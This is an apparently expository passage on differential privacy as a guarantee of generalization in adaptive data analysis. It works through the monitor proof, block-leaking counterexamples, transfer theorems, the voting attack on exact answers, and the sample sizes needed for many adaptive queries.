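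The monitor runs A separately on each of m independent samples, where m is ε/δ rounded down, to get predicates f₁, …, f_m. It also adds the complement of each predicate, 1 − f_ℓ, which has the same gap with the opposite sign. The largest signed gap among these 2m candidates is therefore the largest absolute gap among the m runs. The probability that none of the m runs is bad is at most (1 − δ/ε)^m, which is below 1/2 for this m. So the largest gap is at least 12ε with probability at least 1/2. Since it is never negative, its expected value is at least 6ε.

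Next, the monitor has to pick a candidate with a large gap. It can compute all the gaps exactly, because it may use the population P. That would be absurd for a real algorithm, but the monitor exists only on paper, and privacy restricts how its output depends on the records, not on P. Simply taking the largest gap would not be private, however. The monitor uses the exponential mechanism instead, with the gap as the score. Replacing one record in sample ℓ changes the gaps of that sample's candidates by at most 1/n (for a fixed list of candidates), so the mechanism picks each candidate with probability proportional to

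exp( εn·gap / 2 ).

How much gap does this random choice give up? Let C be the sum of all the weights. A candidate's probability is its weight divided by C, so its gap equals (2/(εn)) times the sum of ln C and the logarithm of its probability. Average this over the mechanism's choice, and the expected gap comes out as (2/(εn))·(ln C − H), where H is the entropy of the choice. C is at least as large as the weight of the best candidate, and the entropy of a choice among 2m candidates is at most ln(2m). On average, then, the chosen gap falls short of the largest one by at most

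(2/(εn))·ln(2m).

Since 2m is at most 2ε/δ, the condition on n keeps this below 2ε. The monitor's chosen candidate therefore has an expected gap above 6ε − 2ε = 4ε.

It remains to check that the monitor is private. A single record belongs to only one of the m samples, so replacing it affects only one of the m runs. All the runs together are therefore (ε, δ)-private, with the same parameters as one run. The exponential mechanism adds another ε, and by composition the monitor is (2ε, δ)-private. The many-sample bound then says that the expected gap of its output is at most

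e^(2ε) − 1 + mδ ≤ e^(2ε) − 1 + ε < 4ε.

The last step holds because e^(2ε) − 1 is below 3ε for every ε up to 1/3. But the expected gap was above 4ε. This is a contradiction, so A outputs a predicate with a gap of 12ε or more with probability less than δ/ε.

To expose a failure of probability β, the monitor needs about 1/β copies, which add δ/β to the bound on its expected gap. When δ/β is much larger than ε, the bound is too weak to give a contradiction, so the smallest failure probability the proof can rule out is about δ/ε.

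If the algorithm is purely private (δ = 0), only the number of records limits the number of copies. Such an algorithm also satisfies the definition for every positive δ, so δ can be set to the smallest value that the condition on n allows. The failure probability is then below 4·exp(−ε²n), for n large enough that this δ is below ε/4.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the monitor would run A a hundred million times and use about 20 trillion records. Nobody has to do this, because the guarantee applies to a single run of A on a single sample.

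### The two published theorems

Nissim and Stemmer's theorem covers any (ε, δ)-private algorithm that outputs a predicate f from a sample of

n ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(8/δ)

records. It says that

Pr[ |f(S) − f(P)| > 13ε ] ≤ (2δ/ε)·ln(2/ε).

Their monitor has no access to the population, so it estimates each population mean from one extra sample that no copy of A has seen. The errors of those estimates account for part of the 13ε. The logarithm comes from turning the average bound into the statement that, with probability at least about ε, the monitor's chosen gap is small. To contradict this, the monitor has to find a bad run almost every time. Each run therefore has to be bad with a probability ln(2/ε) times larger than if finding one half the time were enough. The 2 in front comes from treating overshoots and undershoots separately.

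Bassily and colleagues prove a theorem for any statistic of the whole sample that changes by at most Δ when one record changes. An example is the error rate, on the sample, of the best decision tree of a given size. The population value q(P) of such a statistic q is its expected value on a fresh sample of the same size. Let ε < 1/3, δ < ε/4 and

n ≥ (1/ε²)·ln(4ε/δ).

If an (ε, δ)-private algorithm outputs q, then

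Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| ≥ 18εΔn ] < δ/ε.

For a predicate, Δ = 1/n and the gap is 18ε.

A general statistic need not be an average over records, so the average bound needs another proof. This proof replaces the records of the chosen sample with fresh ones, one position at a time, until the whole sample is new. Each of the n replacements changes the statistic by at most Δ in either direction, so the change lies in a range of width 2Δ, and privacy limits its expected value to 2Δ·(e^ε − 1 + mδ). Adding up the n steps gives 2Δn·(e^ε − 1 + mδ), which for a predicate is twice the earlier bound. This factor of two is the main reason the general theorem has a larger constant than the 12ε above.

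The published proof also contains a small error. It gives each candidate the weight exp(ε·gap/Δ), but the exponent should be half that for the exponential mechanism to be ε-differentially private. With the correct exponent and the same number of records, the argument gives 20εΔn instead of 18εΔn.

Nissim and Stemmer apply their theorem to learning. To prove that a private learner works, one usually shows that the learner is private, that its predictor makes few errors on the sample, and that the predictor generalizes. By their theorem, privacy implies generalization when the learner has enough records and ε and δ are small enough.

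### The results at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰

Nissim and Stemmer use these values to compare their theorem with the moment method. Setting τ = 4ε and solving the condition on δ for β puts the moment theorem in the same form. The gap then exceeds 4ε with probability at most 8·δ^ε. Since δ^ε is 0.79, this bound is 6.4, and more records don't change it.

| ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Gap | Bound on the probability of a larger gap | Records required |
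|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues | 0.04 | 6.4 (no guarantee) | no number is enough |
| Nissim and Stemmer | 0.13 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 502,000 |
| Bassily and colleagues | 0.18 (0.20 with the correction) | 10⁻⁸ | 198,000 |
| Monitor proof for predicates only | 0.12 | 10⁻⁸ | 198,000 |

At ε = 0.01, the moment theorem gives no guarantee until δ is below about 10⁻⁹⁰. A failure probability of 10⁻⁷ requires a δ of about 10⁻⁷⁹⁰ and 525,000 records. With δ = 0, 525,000 records guarantee a gap of at most 0.02 with the same failure probability, compared with the monitor's 0.12. The monitor is the better choice here only because δ is positive, as it is whenever an algorithm uses Gaussian noise.

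Even so, a gap of 0.12 is large for a sample of this size. For a predicate fixed in advance and 198,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the sample mean differs from the population mean by more than 0.007 with probability at most 10⁻⁸. Much of the difference between 0.12 and 0.007 comes from the proof, and recent work gets closer to 0.007, though with less confidence.

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) compares the real case, where the predicate depends on the sample, with a hypothetical one where the two are independent. For any factor γ, the probability of a large gap is at most γ times its probability under independence, plus a remainder. The remainder is the largest amount by which any event's probability exceeds γ times its probability under independence. The definition of differential privacy has the same form, with e^ε as the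 factor and δ as the remainder. But it concerns one record, and the difficulty is in using it to bound the remainder for the whole sample.

Lampert and colleagues use max-information to give explicit numbers for this. With 200,000 records, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, their theorem gives a factor of about e¹⁴ and a remainder of 0.00004. A predicate that is independent of the sample has a gap above 0.01 with probability at most 2·e⁻⁴⁰, which is negligible next to the remainder even when multiplied by e¹⁴. The privately chosen predicate therefore has a gap above 0.01 with probability at most about 0.00004. This gap is a twelfth of the one in the monitor proof, but the failure probability is 4,000 times as large. They also prove that max-information can't do much better here, because privacy alone implies no finite bound on the factor when the remainder is below nδ, here 0.00002. An analyst who needs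 a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ at this δ still has to use the monitor proof.

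## An algorithm that rarely leaks its data: what ε, δ and n each control

The monitor proof bounds the probability of a large gap by δ/ε, which is much larger than δ when ε is small. No proof can lower this bound to about δ. Nissim and Stemmer showed this with an algorithm that usually reveals nothing and occasionally publishes part of its sample.

### Leaking the sample in blocks

Suppose the population is the uniform distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, so that no value occurs twice. The algorithm divides its n records into 1/α blocks of αn records each, and publishes each whole block independently with probability δ. Its output is the predicate that is true for the published values and false for all others.

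Replacing one record affects only one block. The algorithm publishes that block with probability δ, and otherwise its output is the same as before. The replacement therefore changes the probability of any event by at most δ, so the algorithm is (0, δ)-private, however many blocks there are.

The predicate holds for finitely many values, so its population mean is always 0. Each published block adds α to its sample average. The gap is therefore at least α whenever the algorithm publishes at least one block, which happens with probability

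1 − (1 − δ)^(1/α) ≥ 1 − e^(−δ/α) ≥ δ/(2α).

The last step holds for α > δ. With α = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, there are a hundred blocks, and the formula gives a failure probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, or fifty times δ. The exact value is almost 10⁻⁴, or a hundred times δ. The definition of privacy limits the risk to each record, which leaks with probability only one in a million, but a leak of any of the hundred blocks produces a gap.

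The choice of α determines how large a gap the algorithm can produce and how often. With a single block, the gap is 1 with probability δ. With n blocks of one record each, it is at least 1/n with probability about nδ. The expected gap is δ in every case, because each record leaks with probability δ. The bound on the expected gap, e^ε − 1 + δ, also equals δ at ε = 0, so it is exact here.

A (0, δ)-private algorithm is also (ε, δ)-private for every positive ε, so the general theorems apply to it. By the monitor proof, a gap of 12ε or more has probability less than δ/ε. A block leaker with α = 12ε has such a gap with probability about δ/(12ε). The bound on the failure probability is therefore at most about twelve times too large. No theorem for all private algorithms can guarantee a gap of order ε with a failure probability of order δ. Bassily and colleagues extend the example to statistics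 of any sensitivity Δ. Their algorithm leaks in the same way, but the statistic it outputs is Δ times the number of published records in the sample, which gives a gap of αΔn.

### ε and the size of the gap

The block leaker has ε = 0, and its gap is zero in almost every run. An algorithm with δ = 0 can instead have a moderate gap in almost every run.

Suppose the population consists of a billion equally likely values and the sample has 10,000 records. For every value, the algorithm publishes an answer to "is this value in the sample?", which is correct with probability e^(ε/2)/(1 + e^(ε/2)). Survey researchers developed this technique, called *randomized response*, for embarrassing questions. Replacing a record changes the correct answer for at most two values, and each change alters the probability of the output by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The algorithm is therefore (ε, 0)-private.

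The predicate "the published answer for this value is yes" holds slightly more than half the time for values in the sample and slightly less than half the time for other values. The gap is about ε/4 for small ε. At ε = 0.1 it is close to 0.025 in nearly every run. A larger sample makes the gap vary less between runs but does not shrink it, as long as the sample remains a tiny part of the population.

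Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, separate the roles of the two parameters in a single inequality. They imagine an observer who knows the population and sees the output f, but not the sample. Before seeing f, the observer expects any one record to follow the population distribution. By Bayes' rule, seeing f multiplies the probability of each possible value x of that record by

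Pr[output f | the record is x] / Pr[output f].

Under pure privacy, this ratio is at most e^ε, so the observer's expectation of f(S) is at most e^ε·f(P). Applying the same argument to 1 − f gives a lower bound. For every possible output, the expectation is therefore within e^ε − 1 of f(P).

For δ > 0, they prove that the distance is at most

e^ε − 1 + 2c, except with probability δ/c,

for any c > 0. Choosing c = ε gives a distance of about 3ε and a failure probability of δ/ε. For the block leaker, choosing c just below α/2 gives a failure probability of about 2δ/α, twice the true value. The inequality concerns what the observer expects of the sample average, and the actual average also fluctuates around that expectation.

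### Where the additive bound becomes empty

The gap of a function with values in [0,1] can't exceed 1, so the additive bound on the average gap no longer restricts it once e^ε − 1 reaches 1, at ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. Developers of large models often accept a larger ε. The same happens to the high-probability bound at a much smaller ε, since 12ε reaches 1 at about ε = 0.083.

Nothing special happens to the algorithms themselves at ln 2. The additive bound is loose because it uses only half of the definition. If an event has probability p on one sample and p′ on a neighbouring one, pure privacy gives both p ≤ e^ε·p′ and, for the complementary event, 1 − p′ ≤ e^ε·(1 − p). Together these imply

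p − p′ ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, give the general limit, δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The record-swapping proof works with this limit too, so it also bounds the average gap. With δ = 0, the bound is 0.33 at ε = ln 2, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.91 at ε = 3. It can be smaller for a specific algorithm. For example, they calculate that with Laplace noise, the probability of any event changes by at most 1 − e^(−ε/2), which is 0.29 at ε = ln 2.

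These are all upper limits, and lowering a limit need not lower the gap. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) studied training spread over many participants, some of whom send corrupted updates. They found that when privacy is weak, adding noise can make the trained model more sensitive to a single record, because the noise interferes with the filtering of corrupted updates. The effect reverses once the noise is enough to stop the corrupted participants from detecting whether a particular record is in the data.

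### The floor set by n

Even a predicate fixed in advance has sampling error. If its population mean is 1/2, its sample mean differs from that by about 0.4/√n on average, or 0.004 with 10,000 records. Reducing ε far below 1/√n can't remove this error.

*Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (2016) contains a bound that shows the floor explicitly. For an (ε, δ)-private learner, the probability that the gap reaches t is at most

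(5/(4t))·[ e^ε − 1 + δ + √(2·ln 9/(25n)) ].

With n = 10,000, the square root is 0.0042. For t = 0.1 and negligible δ, the bound is 0.18 at ε = 0.01, 0.065 at ε = 0.001, and still 0.052 at ε = 0.

A very small ε also adds a lot of noise to the answers. With 10,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁶, releasing an average at ε = 0.001 requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.53. The average lies between 0 and 1, so the answer would be useless.

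The monitor proof requires n ≥ (1/ε²)·ln(4ε/δ). If ε is too small to meet this condition, an analyst can apply the theorem with a larger ε, since the algorithm also satisfies the definition for that value. The table gives the resulting guarantees for predicates. Its last column shows how often a block leaker with the same δ exceeds the guaranteed gap.

| ε | δ | n | Gap below | Except with probability | Block leaker exceeds this gap with probability |
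|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 200,000 | 0.60 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 | 0.12 | 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 200,000 | 0.12 | 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 million | 0.12 | 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 200,000 | 0.12 | 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 million | 0.012 | 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

At ε = 0.01, reducing δ by a factor of 10,000 makes failure 10,000 times rarer but leaves the gap at 0.12. Starting from 200,000 records, using a hundred times as many and making ε ten times smaller reduces the gap tenfold, but either change alone leaves it the same.

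### Total variation and KL divergence

Bassily and colleagues also examine two weaker stability conditions, each with a single parameter. An algorithm is *η-TV-stable* (TV for total variation) if replacing one record changes the probability of any event by at most η. Ghazi and Issa point out that this is the same as (0, η)-privacy, so a block leaker with δ = η meets the condition.

An algorithm is *ε-KL-stable* if the expected privacy loss between any two neighbouring samples is at most 2ε². For ε up to 1, pure ε-privacy implies ε-KL stability, which implies ε-TV stability. Post-processing preserves KL stability, as it does TV stability. Over k steps on the same data, the KL parameter grows in proportion to √k, while the TV parameter grows in proportion to k.

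Either condition bounds the average gap, because the record-swapping proof needs only a limit on how much each probability changes. Both conditions do much less to prevent large gaps. The table gives an example with a parameter of 0.01, a sample of 200,000 records and a gap of 0.12.

Under TV stability, a block leaker with eight blocks and δ = 0.01 has a gap of at least 0.125 in 7.7% of runs. Adding records doesn't reduce this percentage.

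KL stability excludes that particular algorithm. When it publishes a record that the neighbouring sample lacks, the privacy loss is infinite, so the average loss is infinite too. Rare failures are still possible, though. For independent records, ε-KL stability limits the mutual information between sample and output to 2ε²n nats, which is 40 nats or about 58 bits here. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, prove that if this information is at most d bits, then the gap between a classifier's error rates on the sample and on the population exceeds τ with probability less than

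(d + 1)/(2nτ² − 1).

In the example this is about 1%, and it stays near 1% for larger samples because the limit on d grows in proportion to n. They also construct a learner that reveals a bounded number of bits on average but has a population error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/n, which shows that the dependence on the failure probability can't be improved in general. The average can stay small despite such failures because revealing n bits in one run out of n adds only one bit to it.

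*On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mutual information with *maximal leakage*, a worst-case measure of how much the output can improve an observer's chance of guessing any feature of the sample. Maximal leakage gives a better bound than mutual information. If the maximal leakage is L, the chosen function, with values in [0,1], has a gap of τ or more with probability at most 2·exp(L − 2nτ²). This is the same as the union bound for e^L functions fixed in advance, and for fixed L the bound shrinks exponentially with n.

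In the table, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ give a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. TV stability alone would guarantee this only with η of about 10⁻⁹, because at larger η the eight-block leaker would fail too often. But when η is so far below 1/n, the algorithm can learn almost nothing from its sample. Differential privacy has two parameters, so ε can stay large enough for learning while δ is made tiny with little extra noise.

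## Noisy answers to a long series of adaptive questions

Suppose an algorithm holds a sample of n records, and an analyst asks it for the population means of k queries, which are functions with values in [0,1]. The analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The obvious answer to a query is its sample average, which works well for queries fixed in advance but can fail for adaptive ones, even when the analyst does nothing unusual.

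### Exact answers and the voting attack

Suppose each of 10,000 records has 1,000 yes/no features and a yes/no label, all of which are independent fair coin flips in the population. The features carry no information about the label, so every predictor is right half the time. The analyst, who doesn't know this, asks how often each feature equals the label and receives the exact share of records in the sample. The shares are close to one half, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The analyst then predicts the label by a majority vote, counting each feature's own value if its share was above one half and the opposite value otherwise.

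Because of this rule, the average feature votes correctly on 50.4% of the records in the sample. On a typical sample record, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above half the votes, so the majority vote is right on about 60% of the sample records. When the analyst asks, as question 1,001, how often the majority vote is right, the exact answer is this 60%, although the vote is right on only 50% of new records.

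If the analyst had fixed all 1,001 questions in advance, every answer would have been within 0.023 of its population mean with 95% confidence. Instead, the answer to the last question is off by 0.1. With k features, the gap is about √(k/n)/π as long as k is well below n, so an exact answer can be off by α after roughly 10α²n questions. Bassily and colleagues give the same order of growth. Dwork and colleagues analyse a version with normally distributed features and compare it to Freedman's paradox of 1983, in which a regression on preselected noise variables appears significant. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines an attack that needs no features, in which the analyst submits random guesses for all the labels in a test set and combines them according to their reported accuracies.

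Noise weakens the vote because it makes the analyst flip some features the wrong way. If the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each share, then with 95% confidence all the answers are still within about 0.08 of the sample averages, but the vote scores only 52.4% on the sample.

Splitting the sample would also have worked here, because the 1,001 questions come in only two batches. The analyst could choose the 1,000 feature questions in advance, answer them with half the records, and test the vote on the other half. This requires knowing how many batches there will be. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) develops a method for computing an upper bound on that number from the code of an analysis before anyone runs it. In the worst case, though, every question depends on the answer before it, and splitting leaves only n/k records for each question.

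### The transfer theorem

A *transfer theorem* turns accuracy on the sample into accuracy on the population. Call the full list of questions and answers the *transcript*. Suppose that the algorithm has two properties, whatever the analyst does:

- The transcript is (ε, δ)-differentially private.
- With probability at least 1 − β, all k answers are within α of their sample averages.

Jung and colleagues prove that, for any positive c and d, all k answers are then within

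α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of their population means, except with probability at most β/c + δ/d.

Bassily and colleagues had already proved a theorem of this kind using the monitor. Jung and colleagues replace the monitor with a thought experiment. After the last answer, they discard the sample and draw a new one, S′, from the *posterior*, the probability distribution of the sample given the transcript. The new sample and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the old sample and the transcript, because drawing a sample and then a transcript gives each pair the same probability as drawing the transcript first and then a sample from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − β, the k answers are therefore also within α of their averages on S′.

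This forces the answers to be close to the *posterior means*, the expected values of the queries on S′. Call a transcript bad if it contains an answer a that is more than α + c above the posterior mean of its query q. The quantity

a − α − q(S′)

then has an average above c over all the possible redraws. It can't be larger than 1, because answers and averages lie between 0 and 1. So it must be positive with probability above c, and whenever it is positive, the answer a is inaccurate on S′. Every bad transcript thus leads to an inaccurate answer with probability above c. Since inaccurate answers have a total probability of at most β, bad transcripts have probability at most β/c. The same reasoning covers answers that are too low, within the same total of β/c. Nothing in this step uses privacy.

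Privacy keeps the posterior means close to the population means, as in the earlier argument about an observer who sees only the output. Bayes' rule was enough there for δ = 0, but when δ > 0, some transcripts can be exceptions. Let B be the set of transcripts in which some query's posterior mean is more than t above its population mean, and let q be the worst such query. The record-swapping proof still works if we count only the runs whose transcript falls in B. Writing E_B for an expectation in which all other runs count as zero, it gives

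E_B[q(S)] ≤ e^ε · E_B[q(P)] + δ.

Given the transcript, the expected value of q(S) is the posterior mean, which for transcripts in B exceeds q(P) by more than t. Since q(P) is at most 1, it follows that

t · Pr[B] < (e^ε − 1) · Pr[B] + δ.

Setting t = e^ε − 1 + 2d gives Pr[B] < δ/(2d). The same bound holds for undershoots, so the probability of an overshoot or an undershoot is at most δ/d.

Outside the exceptional cases, each answer is within α + c of its posterior mean, and each posterior mean is within e^ε − 1 + 2d of its population mean. Adding the two distances gives the theorem.

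The number of questions, k, doesn't appear in the bound. It matters only indirectly, because more questions make it harder to keep every answer close to its sample average and to keep the transcript private. Because β is divided by c, β has to be 0.0001 to make β/c equal to 0.05 when c = 0.002. But with Gaussian noise, lowering the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0001 widens the margin of error only modestly.

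For pure privacy, Jung and colleagues have a simpler proof of a better bound. They reveal the records of S′ one at a time. Whatever the earlier records were, the expected value of q on the next one is between e^(−ε) and e^ε times its population mean, so q(S′) concentrates much as it would for independent records. The error is then at most

α + (e^ε − 1) + √(2·ln(2/η)/n),

except with probability β + η, for any η > 0. The only way they know to extend this to positive δ costs a factor of n in δ, which makes the result worse than the general theorem.

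The general proof also covers statistics of the whole sample that change by at most Δ when one record changes. The error bound becomes α + c + (e^ε − 1 + 4d)·nΔ, with the same failure probability. Some questions ask for a choice instead of a number, such as the parameter θ that minimizes a loss L(S, θ). Jung and colleagues turn these *minimization queries* into ordinary ones by treating the excess loss of the algorithm's choice, L(S, θ) minus the smallest possible loss on S, as a statistic and pretending that the algorithm answered "zero". If the loss has sensitivity Δ, the excess loss has sensitivity at most 2Δ, so the last term of the bound doubles.

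### Gaussian noise against splitting the sample

Suppose the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every sample average. Each answer has a mean privacy loss of 1/(2n²σ²), so k answers have a total of ρ = k/(2n²σ²). For any δ, the transcript is then private with

ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(√(πρ)/δ)).

Let β be the failure probability that the analyst will accept for the final result. Jung and colleagues set the failure probability on the sample equal to δ and choose c = d = 2δ/β. The error on the population is then at most

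zσ + (e^ε − 1) + 6δ/β,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability δ/k. More noise increases the first term and reduces the second. It remains to find the σ and δ that give the smallest total.

For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence and 100,000 records, the best choice is σ ≈ 0.0097 and δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵, which gives ε ≈ 0.043. Noise then accounts for about 0.050 of the error, privacy for 0.044 and the last term for 0.006. With these settings, the algorithm can answer 153 questions. Splitting the sample into separate parts of about 454 records, one for each question, allows 220 questions by Hoeffding's inequality.

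| Records | Questions with Gaussian noise | Questions with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153 | 220 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,600 | 1,790 |
| 10,000,000 | 930,000 | 15,000 |

The number of answerable questions grows almost in proportion to n² with noise, but slightly more slowly than n with splitting. The two methods allow the same number of questions, about 307, at about 145,000 records.

Jung and colleagues plot this comparison for the same error and confidence, and find that the earlier transfer theorems need far more records to beat splitting. They need more because of their constants. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Fish, Reyzin and Rubinstein, 2017) quotes the theorem of Bassily and colleagues in a form that requires, for an error of 0.1, ε = 0.1/64 (about 0.0016) and answers within 0.0125 of the sample averages. With these requirements, Gaussian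 noise would beat splitting only at about 450 million records.

Even the newer guarantee permits far more error than the voting attack produces. With a million records, 11,600 features and noise of standard deviation 0.0084, the vote scores 50.2% on the sample. With exact answers it would score 53.4%, still well within the permitted error of 0.1. But the theorem has to hold for every analyst, including one who encodes the whole sample in the low-order digits of an exact answer, and no comparable theorem covers exact answers.

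Computing each answer from the whole sample can be slow. Fish and colleagues instead average over a small random subsample drawn for each question, then add Laplace noise. However large the full sample is, the subsample needs only 2·ln(4k/β)/α² records, or about 2,750 for 11,600 questions at the same error and confidence. Averaging over fewer records makes the answer more sensitive to each one, which calls for more noise, but a record can affect an answer only if it is in the subsample. These two effects roughly cancel, so the total number of records required is of the same order as without subsampling.

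### How many records k answers require

The quadratic growth in the table follows from a short calculation, leaving out constants and logarithms. Keeping k answers private with total parameter ε takes noise of about √k/(nε). The transfer theorem allows ε to be about α, and the noise must also be at most about α. Together these conditions give

n ≈ √k/α².

Bassily and colleagues proved this bound, improving on the √k/α^2.5 that Dwork and colleagues had proved. Plain Gaussian noise can't achieve a better bound. When the noise is larger than the sampling error, the voting attack produces a gap of about √k/(2πnσ). Since σ can't be much larger than α, the gap exceeds α once n falls below about √k/(2πα²).

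Hardt and Ullman in 2014 and Steinke and Ullman in 2015 proved that, if the set of possible records is large enough, no algorithm can answer k adaptive questions to within an error of α with fewer than about √k/α records. At a fixed α, n records are therefore enough for at most about n² questions.

Their attack is similar to the vote. The analyst asks about random predicates whose population means also vary at random, so the algorithm has to use its sample to answer. The analyst keeps a score for every possible record and raises it when the predicate's value on that record agrees with the answer. Each of the n records in the sample accounts for about 1/n of an answer, so after k questions their scores are higher than the others by about k/n, while random fluctuations are about √k. Once k is well above n², the analyst can tell which records are in the sample and ask about the memorizing predicate.

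For a decade, the lower bound of √k/α records and the √k/α² that Gaussian noise achieves differed by a factor of 1/α. Lyu and Talwar (2024) explain in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* that researchers had closed this gap for algorithms that must be accurate on the sample as well as on the population, which need √k/α² records. Lyu and Talwar called extending this lower bound to algorithms that are accurate only on the population an important open question.

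In November 2026 it turned out that no such extension is possible. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved that

n ≈ √k/α + 1/α²

records are enough, up to logarithmic factors. One question alone requires about 1/α² records, so this nearly matches the lower bound. For a million questions and an error of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirement falls from ten million records to 110,000.

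Gribelyuk and colleagues' algorithm gives up accuracy on the sample. The standard calculation needs ε ≈ α because a private transcript can bias the posterior means by about ε. They allow a much larger ε and then correct the bias by weighting the records unequally. If, given the transcript, a certain kind of record is 20% more likely to be in the sample than in the population, dividing the weight of those records by 1.2 removes the bias. They prove that, for a block of about 1/α² records with a private transcript, some set of nearly uniform weights makes the weighted averages accurate for every question the analyst asked.

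These weights depend on the unknown population, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and uses a separate block of records to check the weighted averages. When the check finds an error of more than τ, the algorithm shifts some weight towards or away from the records with high values of the query. Each correction reduces a measure of the distance to the ideal weights by order τ². This measure is at most ε² at the start, so there can be at most about ε²/τ² corrections, however many questions the analyst asks.

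A single checking block would have to stay accurate through about 1/α² corrections, which would take about 1/α³ records. So the algorithm adjusts the weights of the checking block too, and checks it against another block, in a chain of about log(1/α) blocks. From one block to the next, ε falls by half and the permitted number of corrections falls by three quarters, which keeps the size of each block near 1/α². The last block has ε ≈ α and equal weights, but is used for only a few corrections. Only the first block releases k answers, and since its ε is nearly constant, this takes √k/α records instead of √k/α².

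Knowing the possible questions in advance can also reduce the number of records needed. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) uses the transfer theorem to replace √k in the √k/α² bound with the γ₂ norm of the set of queries, which measures how much noise a private algorithm needs to answer them all. This norm is at most √k, and for questions of the form "is this person's income below t?" it grows only logarithmically with the number of thresholds t, because the answers overlap so much.

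### Exponentially many questions

The n² limit applies when the set X of possible records is large. When X is finite and n is large compared with the logarithm of the size of X, an algorithm can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n. Dwork and colleagues showed this using *private multiplicative weights*, a method Hardt and Rothblum developed for privacy in 2010.

The algorithm keeps a guess at the whole population, in the form of a probability for every possible record, and begins with equal probabilities. It answers each question from the guess, after a private test of whether this answer is close to the sample average. If the test fails, it releases a noisy sample average instead and multiplies the probabilities of some records up and others down to bring the guess closer. The KL divergence between the sample and the guess is at most ln|X| at the start, and every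 update reduces it by an amount of order α². There can therefore be only about ln|X|/α² updates. Tests that the guess passes cost almost no privacy, so noise has to cover the updates instead of all k questions. Replacing k by the number of updates in the earlier calculation, and adding a factor of log k for the tests, gives

n ≈ √(log|X|)·log k / α³.

Bassily and colleagues proved this bound. Lyu and Talwar showed that it is nearly the best possible for algorithms that are accurate on both the sample and the population, and that accuracy on the population alone still requires a sample size of about √(log|X|)·log k/α². Gribelyuk and colleagues combined their weighted blocks with private multiplicative weights and reached √(log|X|)/α², up to powers of log k and log(1/α). So giving up accuracy on the sample also reduces the required sample size by a factor of about 1/α when the set of possible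 records is finite.

The algorithm is slow because it must be able to update every probability in its guess. For records with 100 yes/no attributes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities, or about 10³⁰. Hardt, Ullman and Steinke proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that answers many more than n² adaptive questions takes time exponential in the number of attributes.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* how encryption leads to this result. The analyst picks a population in which each record consists of a number and a secret key. To ask about a predicate, the analyst encrypts its value for each number under the matching key and sends the whole list. The algorithm has the keys for the records in its sample, so it can decrypt their values, but an efficient algorithm can't tell the other values from random noise.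 It can therefore base its answer only on the values in the sample, and the attack with n² questions succeeds. An algorithm with exponential time could break the encryption.

The population in this attack is very unusual because it contains only one of the astronomically many possible keys for each number. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) shows that an efficient algorithm can succeed when the population is more spread out. The algorithm must be able to draw records from a known reference distribution, and no record can be more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as in the reference. For example, if an experiment's feature distribution is known but the rule that assigns the labels isn't, the reference pairs the features with coin-flip labels, and λ is 1/2. The algorithm needs about log k/(λα⁴) records, plus a term for the failure probability,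 and its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

Like private multiplicative weights, this algorithm corrects a guess whenever the guess gives a wrong answer. But it doesn't use differential privacy, and it stores the guess as a short list of the queries that the guess got wrong, estimating answers by drawing records from the reference distribution. There are at most about 1/(λα²) corrections, and their times and directions are enough to reconstruct the entire series of questions without the sample. Few combinations of times and directions are possible, so the union bound covers every series of questions that could arise. Because of the α⁴ in the denominator, the algorithm requires a large sample when the error has to be small.

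### Weaker conditions than privacy

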